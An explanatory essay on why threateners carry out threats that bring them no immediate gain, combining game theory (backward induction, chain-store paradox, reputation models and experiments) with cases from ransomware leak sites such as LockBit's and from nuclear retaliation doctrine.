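# Why a threatener might carry out a threat that brings it no gain

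## The puzzle of carrying out a refused threat

In a threat, one agent, the threatener, announces that it will cause harm unless another agent, the target, meets a demand. The threat is meant to change what the target does, and it has failed to do so once the target refuses. Carrying it out at that point, called execution, usually leaves the threatener worse off and gains nothing from the target. Threateners sometimes do it anyway. Kidnappers have killed captives for whom nobody paid, and ransomware gangs have published the files of companies that refused their demands. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, gives the simplest version of the puzzle.

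### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about their own money. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

The game has three moves. Alice threatens or keeps quiet, Bob yields or refuses, and after a refusal Alice carries out the threat or drops it.

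| How the game ends | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob yields | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice drops the threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

The $500 difference between Alice's last two rows is the cost of execution, which is the amount the threatener loses by carrying out the threat instead of dropping it after the refusal.

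Backward induction means solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player does what is best for them at each point. Alice moves last. If Bob has refused, she can press the button and keep $9,500 or walk away with $10,000, so she walks away. Bob can predict this, so he expects $10,000 if he refuses and $9,000 if he yields, and he refuses. The threat therefore gains Alice nothing, though it doesn't hurt her either, because making a threat is free in this game. Baumann acknowledges in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that he leaves out the cost of making a threat, such as the time it takes to prepare one. If that cost were even one dollar, Alice would do better not to make the threat.

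The size of Bob's loss, twenty times what Alice would pay to hurt him, makes no difference. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, reaches the same conclusion about nuisance suits, which are lawsuits with so little chance of success that their only point is a settlement. If the defendant won't settle, the plaintiff gives up, because a trial would cost him more than he can expect to win. The defendant foresees this and offers nothing, so the plaintiff never files. This would be true even if the defendant's legal bill were a hundred times the plaintiff's, because the plaintiff's last decision depends only on his own costs.

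As a rule of thumb, Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the threatener can gain more than she risks, the target loses less by paying than the further amount he would lose by being punished, and the punishment hurts the target more than the threatener. Alice's threat easily passes all three tests (the ratios are 2, about 0.11 and 20), yet it fails. The ratios probably describe how tempting a threat is once the target sees some real chance that it will be carried out. Bob should pay as soon as he puts that chance above one in ten, but nothing in the payoffs explains why he would put it above zero. Baumann lists credibility among his open questions. A threat is credible if the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out if he refuses.

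### Why "carry out" can look like an equilibrium

The game has another solution, which seems sound as long as Bob never refuses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose Alice plans to threaten Bob and to press the button if he refuses, and Bob plans to yield. Bob can't improve on this, since refusing would leave him with nothing instead of $9,000. Alice can't improve on her $11,000 by dropping the plan to press the button, because Bob yields and she never has to press it. So these plans, including Alice's plan to carry out the threat, form a Nash equilibrium.

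The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' plans must form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. A subgame is the rest of the game from some later move onward, even if the players never expect to reach that move. The subgame after Bob's refusal contains only Alice's decision whether to press the button, and pressing it would leave her $500 worse off than not pressing it, so her plan fails the test. Selten later shared the Nobel economics prize for work of this kind, which aims, in the words of the prize's *Award ceremony speech*, to exclude "improbable or unreasonable equilibria".

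Rasmusen's standard case is a monopolist that threatens a price war against any firm entering its market. The monopolist earns 300 if no rival enters. If one does, the monopolist earns 50 by sharing the market and 0 by fighting a price war, so it shares. The rival knows this and enters. Rasmusen also describes a related test in which the players occasionally make mistakes. Suppose Bob means to yield but refuses by accident one time in a hundred. Alice's plan to press the button now costs her $5 on average, while a plan to back down would cost her nothing.

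### Threats that nobody can bind themselves to

The result also holds in a longer game. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies one in which the threatener can carry out the threat only once, and can't bind herself to carry it out if the target refuses or to hold back if the target pays. If carrying out the threat is costly to her, she extracts nothing, even with infinitely many rounds. To get any money, she would have to be willing to carry out the threat after a missed payment. But doing so would end the game and leave her with the cost, so at that point she is always better off doing nothing.

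If execution instead benefits the threatener and the game has a known last round, the target never pays and the threatener carries out the threat immediately. She will carry it out in the last round whatever the target has paid before, so the target pays nothing in that round. In the round before, she has no payment to wait for and might as well act then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

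If there is no last round, a stream of payments can keep Alice from carrying out her threat. The lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) give the range of payments that works. Suppose carrying out the threat is worth b to the threatener and costs the target v, with v larger than b, and a dollar next period is worth δ dollars now, where δ is a little below 1. A payment of p in every period is then worth p/(1 − δ) today. The payment has to be at least (1 − δ)b, or the threatener would rather carry out the threat, and at most (1 − δ)v, or the target would rather suffer it. If pressing the button earned Alice $300 instead of costing her $500, Bob's loss were $10,000, and δ were 0.95, any payment between $15 and $500 per period would work. The payments deter Alice only as long as she expects more of them, so a single lump sum would not protect Bob. There is also an equilibrium in which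 Bob pays nothing and Alice carries out the threat immediately.

The result for costly threats assumes that the threatener must do all of the harm or none of it. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) show in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* that if she can do the harm in small pieces, or take small, visible risks of causing all of it, a costly threat can extract a steady income. She punishes each missed payment a little, because if she let one pass, the target would stop paying.

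One example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who quarrelled with his ambassador and was ordered home. He held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain, and threatened to reveal them unless the king gave him money and let him stay. Publishing them all would have made him a despised traitor in both countries, so the court thought his demands ridiculous. D'Eon then printed a pamphlet with a few scraps of the letters and vague hints about the rest, after which he got his allowance and stayed in London.

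Leaking a few scraps makes sense, though, because d'Eon still had the rest of the letters and the king could still pay. Carrying out a threat is harder to explain when it leaves the threatener with nothing more to threaten, as when Alice presses her only button or a kidnapper kills the captive.

### What "no gain" leaves out

Bob has nothing to send Alice after she has ruined him, so she gains nothing from him, but she may still gain from somebody else. If she plans to threaten Bob's neighbour next week, carrying out this threat could be worth the $500. Baumann thinks the overall effect could help or hurt the threatener, because carrying out a threat makes the next one more believable but also warns everyone that the threatener is a bad person to deal with. He guesses that the damage outweighs the benefit in most cases, but he isn't confident of it, and the answer surely differs between a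 mafia and a shopkeeper.

Carrying out a threat also differs from doing harm that would have happened without any threat. Suppose Alice wants to build a wall that will block Bob's view, and offers to give up the plan for $1,000. If Bob refuses and she builds it, the explanation is that she wanted a wall. If she has no use for a wall and builds it only because Bob refused, she is carrying out a threat. Baumann bases the distinction on a "default option", roughly what each side would have done if it were pursuing its own interests, and concedes that the distinction is vague. By his test, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency technically counts as extortion, at least against someone who would otherwise have walked past.

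Any count of the damage that threats do depends on what would have happened without them. The harm in Shavell and Spier's beneficial threats is mostly harm that, like the wall, would have happened anyway, so it would be a mistake to blame the threat for all of it. Retaliation differs because it answers a harmful act by the other side, but a country deciding whether to retaliate faces the same final choice as Alice, since the other side has already acted and hitting back would do the country some harm.

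### When the harm falls on someone else

In many of the worst cases, the threatener harms someone other than the one who refused. The United Nations' *International Convention against the Taking of Hostages* (1979) defines a hostage as someone whom a captor holds and threatens to kill, injure or keep detaining "in order to compel a third party" to do something. That third party is the target. For studying threats in general, a wider definition is more useful. A hostage in this sense is any person or other being whose welfare a threatener puts at risk to pressure a target who cares about that welfare, whether or not the hostage is held captive.

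Suppose Alice's button instead destroys $10,000 belonging to a third person, Carol, and Bob would give up $4,000 of his own to prevent this. He should now pay the $1,000 only if he thinks there is more than a one in four chance that Alice will carry out the threat if he refuses. If he cared nothing for Carol, the threat would give him no reason to pay. Alice's last decision is the same as before, since pressing the button would still lose her $500. Carol has no move in the game, and she loses the full $10,000 if Alice presses the button, regardless of how much Bob minds.

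Carol's position gets worse if Bob has good reasons to refuse. Baumann imagines terrorists who have captured an American journalist and demand $1 million from the US government. The government may value her life at far more than that and still do better by refusing, because a ransom would strengthen the group and encourage others to do the same. Baumann thinks the captors would lose little by killing her.

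### Five reasons to go ahead

If Alice presses the button after all, at least one assumption of the simple game must be false. There are five main candidates.

1. Reputation: the game has one target and no audience, whereas a real threatener may carry out a threat so that other targets will pay.
2. Prior commitment: the game lets Alice decide afresh after the refusal, whereas a real threatener may already have given up the option of backing down or made it expensive.
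3. Spite: the game assumes that Alice cares only about her own money, whereas some agents will pay to make another agent worse off, for its own sake.
4. Error: the game assumes that the players know the payoffs and reason correctly, whereas a real threatener may misjudge what execution will cost or bring in, or mistake a delay for a refusal.
5. Values under which execution is cheap or welcome: the game assumes that pressing the button is a real loss to Alice, whereas for some agents the harm serves another aim, or the cost barely registers.

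Alice doesn't need much spite to carry out the threat. If she values each dollar Bob loses at more than five cents, ruining him is worth more to her than the $500. A low cost is a weaker reason to carry out the threat, since even a cost of one cent is a reason to drop it, but when the cost is low, any of the other four reasons will be enough even if it is slight.

None of this explains why Bob refused. If he knew that Alice would press the button, and that paying would stop her, he would send the $1,000 and she would not press it. Rasmusen describes a version of the nuisance suit in which a malicious plaintiff gets satisfaction worth a tenth of whatever the defendant loses. Going to trial leaves this plaintiff with −1 and giving up leaves him with −3, so his malice makes the threat of a trial credible. The defendant knows this, so they settle for about 31 and there is no trial.

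So an execution usually also requires the target to have a reason to refuse. Often the reason is private information, meaning that one side knows something about its own costs, strength or resolve that the other doesn't. For example, Bob can't see how spiteful Alice is and underestimates her spite. Or he believes her but refuses anyway, because paying would invite other threateners or because he expects her to press the button even if he pays. Counting executions as a share of all threats would therefore be misleading, since a threatener whom everybody believes might never carry out a threat despite being entirely ready to. The execution rate, which is the share of refused threats that threateners carry out, measures this readiness.

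## Ransomware gangs that publish stolen data

A ransomware gang breaks into an organisation's computers, encrypts the files so that nobody there can open them, and offers to sell the key. An organisation that can restore its files from backups doesn't need the key. Dutch research summarised in University of Twente's *Ransomware* found that organisations with usable backups were 27 times less likely to pay. Since about 2019, according to Meurs et al. (2023), gangs have been trying double extortion, in which they copy the files before encrypting them and threaten to sell or publish the copies if the organisation doesn't pay.

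For several years, LockBit was one of the most prolific of these gangs. According to *Inside LockBit* (2025), the intruders usually break into a network, move through it, copy out sensitive data and encrypt the originals. If talks fail, LockBit names the victim on its leak site, a public web page with a countdown, and threatens to post the files when the countdown ends.

The target is the organisation whose data was stolen, and the gang carries out its threat by publishing the data. There are often hostages too, in the wide sense, because the files may hold records of patients, employees or witnesses who have no say in whether the organisation pays. In early 2024, LockBit threatened to publish data stolen from Fulton County, Georgia. Court watchers cited by Krebs on Security (2024) thought a full leak could put lives at risk and jeopardise criminal trials.

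The second threat, to publish the data, raises the ransom. In the Dutch research, victims who paid gave about 5.5 times as much when the gang had also stolen data. In an analysis of 353 attacks reported to the Dutch police, Meurs et al. found that gangs also demand more in these cases.

### What a gang gives up by publishing

If the victim refuses to pay, the gang can forget about the files, look for a buyer, or post them for anyone to download. Posting them takes storage and bandwidth, which some gangs lack. The gang also gives up whatever a buyer would have paid for the only copy, and it ends the bargaining, because the victim can no longer buy secrecy. These costs are probably small next to a six-figure ransom, but a gang that cared only about this victim's money would have little reason to bear them.

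A gang can sometimes still gain from a victim that refuses to pay. *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* tracks 1,856 victims through LockBit's leak site and finds that some listings still carried a price after publication. LockBit removed those listings at much more variable times than the others, which suggests that it was still selling or negotiating. A gang can also leak a little at a time, as the Chevalier d'Eon did with his king's letters. LockBit, for example, posted teaser documents from Fulton County before the deadline passed.

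Once the whole archive is public, though, the victim has little left to pay for. The natural explanation for publishing anyway is that it makes the next victim more likely to pay. Max Smeets, a researcher who has studied LockBit closely, argues in a talk summarised in SentinelOne's *LABScon24 Replay* that ransomware gangs, unlike most hackers, want publicity because they need future victims to believe them. Game theorists had some trouble making this seemingly obvious explanation work.

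### Selten's chain store

Reinhard Selten, who devised the test that Alice's threat failed, described this difficulty in 1978 as the chain-store paradox. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) gives the payoffs. A chain has branches in 20 towns. In each town, one rival decides whether to open a shop. The rivals decide in turn, each knowing everything that happened before. If a rival stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5 in that town. If it enters, the chain can share the market, and they earn 2 each, or start a price war, and both earn 0. Entering corresponds to defying a threat, and starting a price war corresponds to carrying it out.

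Most people instinctively think the chain should fight the first few rivals. If it frightened off 17 of the 20 rivals and shared with the last three, it would earn 91, compared with 40 for sharing with all 20.

Backward induction rules out fighting early rivals to deter later ones. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters whatever happened in the other 19 towns. A price war in town 19 therefore can't scare off the rival in town 20, so the chain has no reason to fight there either, and the rival in town 19 enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* the odd result that even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still confidently expect it to share.

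The argument depends on everyone knowing which town is last. No gang knows who its last victim will be, so the paradox doesn't directly apply. Milgrom and Roberts show that fighting can be an equilibrium when the line of rivals never ends, but also that such a game has many other equilibria. An endless horizon therefore makes a fearsome reputation possible, but is not enough reason to expect one.

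### A little doubt about the threatener

The better answer drops a different assumption, that the rivals know exactly what the chain wants. Rosenthal suggested in 1981 that players should treat one another's choices as uncertain. If the last rival thinks the chain might fight, entering is a bit less attractive. That gives the chain a reason to fight the previous rival, and the effect can grow as the same reasoning is applied to earlier towns.

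In 1982, two papers in the same journal issue built a full theory of reputation on rivals' doubts about the incumbent. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) assume that rivals see a small chance that the incumbent is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. Milgrom and Roberts make fighting costly for every incumbent, but let rivals suspect that this one may follow a simple rule, such as always fighting. Either way, an ordinary incumbent can imitate the fighter. If it shares even once, it gives itself away and loses all later deterrence, because every rival from then on enters, as in Selten's argument.

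In Kreps and Wilson's model, an entrant gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the incumbent shares the market, and b − 1 if it enters and the incumbent fights, where b is between 0 and 1. An ordinary incumbent gets a in each market the entrant stays out of, where a is greater than 1, 0 if it shares, and −1 if it fights. A tough incumbent gets 0 from fighting and −1 from sharing, so it always fights.

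Kreps and Wilson use an example in which b = 0.5 and the incumbent has a 10% initial chance of being tough. An entrant with n markets left, counting its own, stays out if it thinks that chance is above bⁿ. This threshold is 6.25% with four markets left, so 10% is enough to deter the entrant, but it rises to 12.5% with three left, and the entrant comes in.

| Markets left | Belief that the incumbent is tough | What the entrant does | Chance that an ordinary incumbent fights if the entrant comes in |
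|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | Stays out | 1 |
| 4 | 10% | Stays out | 7/9 |
| 3 | 10% | Enters | 1/3 |
| 2, after one fight | 25% | Either | 1/3 |
| 1, after two fights | 50% | Either | 0 |

In equilibrium, an ordinary incumbent with three markets left fights with probability one-third, because that leaves the next entrant exactly undecided about entering. If an ordinary incumbent always fought, a fight would reveal nothing. The belief that the incumbent is tough would stay at 10%, and the next entrant would come in anyway, so the fight would be wasted. If an ordinary incumbent never fought, a fight would prove toughness and keep everyone else out, so an ordinary incumbent would want to fight. With two markets left, the entrant is undecided when the belief is 25%. If an ordinary incumbent fights with probability f, Bayes' rule puts the belief after a fight at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9f), which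 equals 0.25 when f is 1/3.

The entrant with three markets left can't tell which kind of incumbent it faces. There is a 10% chance that the incumbent is tough and will certainly fight, and a 90% chance that it is ordinary and will fight a third of the time, so the overall chance of a fight is 40%. Entering is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 50%, so the entrant goes in, although four times out of ten it will end up worse off than if it had stayed out.

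With 20 markets, the first 17 entrants stay out without a fight. Much smaller doubts are enough if there are more markets. Kreps and Wilson calculate that a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent is tough keeps entrants out as long as more than ten markets remain. As the number of markets grows, the ordinary incumbent's average earnings per market approach a if there is any doubt at all, and are zero if there is none. A similar equilibrium can exist even if all the entrants know that the incumbent is ordinary, but aren't certain that the others know.

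The theory explains why threats are credible, but it doesn't straightforwardly predict that many will be carried out. In the example, nobody refuses until the end. Milgrom and Roberts show that as the doubt approaches zero, so does the chance of a fight, but the deterrent effect does not.

Most ransomware victims refuse to pay, so the example has to include companies that refuse even when they expect their files to be published. Milgrom and Roberts include similar cases in their model, where some entrants find the market so attractive that they enter even when they are sure of a price war. A company with good backups and few sensitive files is in much the same position, because publication would hurt it less than paying the ransom. The gang publishes its files to influence onlookers who have more to lose. If the gang keeps encountering such companies and wants to keep its reputation, it has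 to keep publishing.

Kreps and Wilson's second model gives another reason threats might be carried out often. In it, a single entrant faces the incumbent repeatedly, and each side is unsure how tough the other is. Both may hold out through many rounds of losses, because whoever gives way first loses the rest of the game. Ransomware victims seldom have a reason to do this, since most expect to face the gang only once.

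Impatience weakens the mechanism. If a payoff in the next market is worth less than 1/(a + 1) of the same payoff now, an ordinary incumbent gives in at the first challenge. When a = 2, that threshold is one third.

### Students in the incumbent's seat

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, tested the model with paid subjects at Princeton University, who played either defenders or entrants. Each defender faced eight entrants in turn in some sessions and four in others. A defender had a one-third chance of being "committed", which meant that fighting always earned more than letting an entrant in. The other defenders earned 160 for letting an entrant in and 70 for fighting, so carrying out the threat earned them 90 less. Entrants knew the one-third chance and could see how the defender had treated earlier entrants, but didn't know which type of defender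 they faced.

Subjects defending against four entrants were just as likely to fight early on as those defending against eight. According to the model, uncommitted defenders facing only four entrants should fight early challengers much less often, because there are fewer people left to deter.

A tough record did deter challenges. Entrants who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge than those who had not. But defenders fought early entrants less than the model predicted, even though a reputation would have been most useful then, and they fought late entrants more. With practice they moved closer to the model's predictions but never fully matched them. Tingley and Walter attribute the remaining gap to some subjects caring less about money and others not being very good at the game.

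The excess of late fighting matters most for explaining why someone would carry out a threat after it has been refused. Those defenders gave up 90 to impress very few people, so a calculated concern for reputation can't explain all of the excess. Habit, miscalculation or irritation probably played some part.

Jung, Kagel and Levin had run an earlier version with eight entrants and the same payoffs. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, they report that ordinary incumbents often fought early on, even in sessions where the experimenters had planted no tough ones. They reject several of the exact model's predictions, but their results give the broad idea some support, since subjects seem to bring their own suspicions about toughness into the laboratory.

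Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005), in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, model how this happens without assuming that everybody reasons their way to an equilibrium. In their model, some short-run players just learn from what they have seen, and sophisticated long-run players act to teach them. The model fits data from 28 experimental sessions of trust and entry games much better than the standard equilibrium models do. It also seems closer to a ransomware case, because a company's lawyers are unlikely to compute the probability that a gang is tough but may well ask what happened to the last company that refused to pay.

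### How many refusers see their data published

Measuring how often gangs carry out their threats would require a list of the victims who refused to pay and a record of whose files were then published. Leak sites provide a rough version of the record but not the list.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* finds that 8.5% of the victims with a countdown on LockBit's site disappeared from it before their data was published, which suggests that they settled privately. If all of them did, LockBit published the data of nearly every listed victim that did not settle, at least according to its site.

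According to Sophos' *LockBit in Action*, LockBit's storage problems were so bad that many of the claims on its site to have published data were false, and there was nothing to download after the deadline. Affiliates, the freelance attackers who use LockBit's software, complained about this in public. Sophos adds that in some cases there may have been no data to publish, which is quite possible because gangs bluff. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) models such bluffing as a game in which the victim has to respond to a claim of theft that may be false.

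Police data differ greatly from what the leak site shows. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) matched three sets of Dutch records from 2019 to 2022: attacks reported to the police, cases handled by the country's leading incident response company (a firm that helps victims recover), and entries on leak sites. The counts show how many of the attacks known to the police or the response company also appeared on a leak site.

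| Size of victim | Attacks known to police or response company | Also on a leak site |
|---|---|---|
| Large (251 or more employees) | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Medium (51 to 250) | 81 | 14 (17%) |
| Small (50 or fewer) | 317 | 8 (2.5%) |

These figures cast doubt on the idea that gangs expose everyone who refuses to pay. They don't measure how often gangs carry out the threat, because the middle column includes victims who paid and victims whose attackers stole nothing. But even if half of the large companies had paid, and no payer was listed, the 11 on leak sites would be fewer than half of those that didn't pay. Either many of these attacks involved no theft, or gangs left many refusals unpunished.

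The records on both sides are incomplete. Neither the police nor the response company knew of another 30 victims that appeared on leak sites. Meurs and colleagues explain that a leak site may show only a victim's name, without any files, and that some gangs lack the resources to publish every case. Gangs may also prefer famous victims, or leave out small firms because boasting about them wouldn't help the gang's image.

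LockBit nominally carries out its threat against a very high share of the victims who reach its countdown. The rate among all victims who refuse to pay is unknown and probably a good deal lower, so anyone who treats a leak site as a full record of refusals will overestimate how reliably gangs carry out their threats.

### Who pays

Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, publishes the best-known data on ransom payments. *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025) reports that 23% of the victims in Coveware's data paid in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share the company had recorded, down from 28% in early 2024. The average payment fell by two-thirds in one quarter, to $376,941, and the median fell to $140,000. When the gang had stolen data without encrypting anything, so that publication was its main threat, only 19% paid, according to TechRadar's *The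 end of ransomware*.

A survey by the security company Sophos shows no such collapse. In its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of the organisations whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the four-year average of about half. Sophos' figure covers only these organisations, while Coveware's also includes cases of pure data theft. Both companies sell security services, and neither has a random sample of victims. It seems fairly safe to say that most victims of pure data theft refuse to pay, at least among those who call in a firm like Coveware. It is less clear whether victims in general have become much less willing to pay since 2024.

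The size of the demand also affects whether victims pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the gang Akira, which attacks large numbers of mid-sized companies, asks for relatively little, and gets paid more often than average. A modest demand makes sense when victims don't think publication would be a catastrophe.

### What payment buys

Paying a gang is worthwhile only to the extent that it makes publication less likely, so a victim who is certain that the gang will publish if refused may still have no reason to pay. If publication would cost the victim L, and its probability is q after refusal and r after payment, the victim should pay up to (q − r)L. Suppose L is $1 million and q is 90%. If the gang can be trusted, so that r is 10%, the victim should pay up to $800,000. If r is 60%, the limit drops to $300,000. Publishing the files of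 everyone who refuses raises q but doesn't lower r.

A ransomware gang needs a reputation for keeping promises as well as for carrying out threats, because victims may worry that it will publish their data even if they pay. Entrants in Kreps and Wilson's model don't have this worry, since an entrant who stays out of the market is safe.

Economists have tested that kind of reputation with a lending game. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988), a lender decides whether to lend and a borrower then decides whether to repay, over eight rounds. Most borrowers do better by keeping the money, but a few have payoffs that make repaying the better choice. In theory, even the dishonest borrowers should repay at first, to pass as honest, and cheat more and more often towards the end.

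Camerer and Weigelt found roughly this pattern. To fit the data, they had to assume that subjects believed, before the experiment, that there was about a 17% chance that a player would cooperate even when it didn't pay. Neral and Ochs got similar results with the same payoffs in *Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* (1992). But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically in a direction that the theory did not predict. People do seem to build reputations for honesty, but the theory does not reliably predict how far they will go to do so.

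Ransomware gangs have long claimed to keep their word. Northwave's *A New Phase in Ransomware* says the traditional rule was to honour the deal once the victim had paid, to stay credible, and reports that a gang called Nova broke this rule. The security company Binary Defense describes another gang, arrested by Dutch police, that usually leaked the data even after payment. Binary Defense considered this foolish, because victims have no reason to pay such a gang, and added that most groups behave better.

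The strongest evidence comes from Operation Cronos, in which international police seized LockBit's servers in February 2024. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* recounts that the gang had been promising to delete victims' data if they paid, but hadn't done so. Even if the gang never publishes the data, a victim who paid remains exposed to a second demand, or to whoever gets hold of the servers next. Coveware, quoted in SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*, advises that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility".

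### Where reputation should matter less

If gangs keep their word for the sake of future victims, they should be less careful where future victims can't see what they do. LockBit's failure to delete stolen files fits this prediction well. In the lending game, a lender finds out at once when a borrower cheats, but a ransomware victim can't tell whether a copy of its data still exists. LockBit could therefore break its promise to delete data repeatedly without hurting its reputation, until the police opened its servers.

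Publication follows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Dutch victims with more than 250 employees were about nine times as likely to appear on a leak site as the smallest firms. A gang that wants an audience would be expected to publish larger firms' data more often, since exposing a well-known company frightens more people than exposing a small one. But the small firms may also have faced cruder attacks that stole no data, and the Dutch counts can't separate the two explanations.

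LockBit's empty listings also suggest that the gang may have cared mainly about appearing to carry out its threats. A page marked as published mostly serves that purpose, even if nobody can download the files, whereas a gang acting out of spite would care whether the data really got out. The storage trouble is a more mundane explanation, though, and the affiliates' complaints suggest that at least some of them wanted real publication.

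A change of name ought to matter because a gang loses the track record attached to the old one. LockBit kept its name after Cronos, but Smeets's research, as described in Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*, found that the operation destroyed the gang's reputation along with its infrastructure. LockBit quickly restored its services, but its activity went into a lasting decline. In May 2025 somebody leaked a database from its affiliate panel, which is the subject of *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware* concludes from the leaked data that LockBit had only two or three very successful affiliates left, and that it very often asked for less than $20,000.

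A ruined reputation could explain this evidence, but so could the police taking LockBit's servers, arresting some of its affiliates and offering its victims free decryption keys. The evidence also does not show whether LockBit carried out fewer of its threats once its reputation was worth less, as the theory predicts.

Ransomware gangs have reason to protect their reputations even when they risk being shut down. Nearly half of the groups in the Dutch research stopped operating after interventions such as arrests and takedowns. But in Kreps and Wilson's model, the incentive to protect a reputation depends on the chance of surviving until the next target, and a gang with hundreds of victims a year nearly always survives that long. Even a gang that expects to last only another six months has many more victims to threaten. The exception is a gang that has already decided to quit. It should stop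 publishing unless it has other reasons to, and records from gangs' last weeks could help test this.

At its height, between 2022 and 2024, LockBit had 194 affiliates, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat Europe 2025* (2025). Of these, 110 reached negotiations with a victim and 80 were paid. An affiliate who holds out for the full price and gets nothing bears the whole loss, while everyone who works under the LockBit name benefits from looking tough. Affiliates should therefore be more willing to compromise than the gang as a whole would like, and they do seem to be. Smeets found that after a few weeks without payment, affiliates may accept a smaller sum in exchange for not publishing.

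The leak site partly corrects for this. It belongs to the gang's operators, who have a stake in every affiliate's ransoms, and its countdown is public, so letting a threat lapse is embarrassing. An attacker with no brand or site has much less to lose by dropping a threat.

A ransomware gang that already has the files and a working website loses little by posting them, so even a faint hope of frightening the next victim is reason enough to do it. So is a mild grudge against a company that wasted its time. Kidnappers who kill a captive lose their only leverage and risk a murder charge, so they would need a stronger reason to carry out their threat.

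## Nuclear retaliation after deterrence has failed

A ransomware gang can gain from publishing one victim's files because later victims will take its threats more seriously. A country that has just lost its cities in a nuclear attack probably has nobody left to influence in this way, and its threat to retaliate has already failed to prevent the attack. Retaliating might still destroy some of the enemy's remaining weapons or keep the attacker from dominating the survivors, and after a small strike it might deter a second one. After an all-out strike, though, retaliation would mainly kill millions more people, most of whom had no say in the attack. They are hostages in the wide sense, because the threat puts their lives at risk in order to restrain their government.

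Nuclear deterrence depends on the enemy expecting retaliation even when retaliating would bring no gain. Zagare (2023) points out that classical deterrence theory allows one player to make both rational and irrational decisions in the same game. Prior commitment is a tidier explanation, because a government can rationally arrange, before any attack, for retaliation to follow. How firmly this binds the government depends on whether someone must still choose to retaliate after an attack.

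### Schelling's ways of binding oneself

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He noticed that having fewer options can be an advantage. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

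| Way of binding oneself | Nuclear example | Who still chooses after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the option of backing down | A machine that launches by itself and that nobody can stop | Nobody |
| Delegating the decision | Giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch | The commanders |
| Staking something on it | A leader's public vow to retaliate | The leader, who pays a price for backing down |
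| Leaving something to chance | Putting missiles on hair-trigger alert in a crisis | A leader or officer, unless a weapon goes off by accident |

Delegating launch authority to commanders makes retaliation more likely if they are more willing to fire than the leader is. They may be angrier, and anger can commit people to revenge that harms them, as it does in ordinary quarrels. But a commander can also decide after an attack that more deaths are pointless, or might launch when there has been no attack at all.

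A public vow to retaliate seems a weak commitment when the attack is all-out. A leader who breaks a vow in a border dispute may lose an election or the trust of allies. After a full nuclear attack there may be no more elections, so the penalty for backing down would disappear when it is most needed to hold the leader to the vow.

A state that can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still take steps that make an accidental one more likely, and the enemy may back down to escape the risk. Schwarz and Sonin's threatener likewise takes small, visible risks of causing the full harm. Leaving something to chance in this way can win a crisis, but it gives nobody a reason to retaliate after the missiles have landed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, observe that delegation, public threats and hair-trigger alerts all leave a human being who must decide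 to launch, barring mechanical failure. To remove that human decision, a state would need a machine that could launch on its own.

### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described the extreme version in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device that could destroy all human life, with a computer that would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. The threat would be frightening and hard to doubt, but Kahn didn't recommend the machine because he thought it would be far too hard to control.

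Even a doomsday machine depends on human choice, because people have to build it and switch it on. If they also give it an off switch, leaving it on after an attack is another choice, and the enemy can hope that someone will turn it off.

The Soviet Union built something less extreme, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once the system was active, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

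Perimeter was semi-automatic. The machinery determined who had authority to launch, but an official in a bunker still had to decide whether to do it, and nobody knows what he would have done. The system may still be active in some form, though outsiders can't say confidently how much of the launch decision is now automatic.

Moscow did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War, which suggests that the system was meant more to keep retaliation possible after the leaders were dead than to make the threat more believable. It could also have made a hasty launch less tempting, since leaders who trust that retaliation can happen without them have less need to fire on an uncertain warning.

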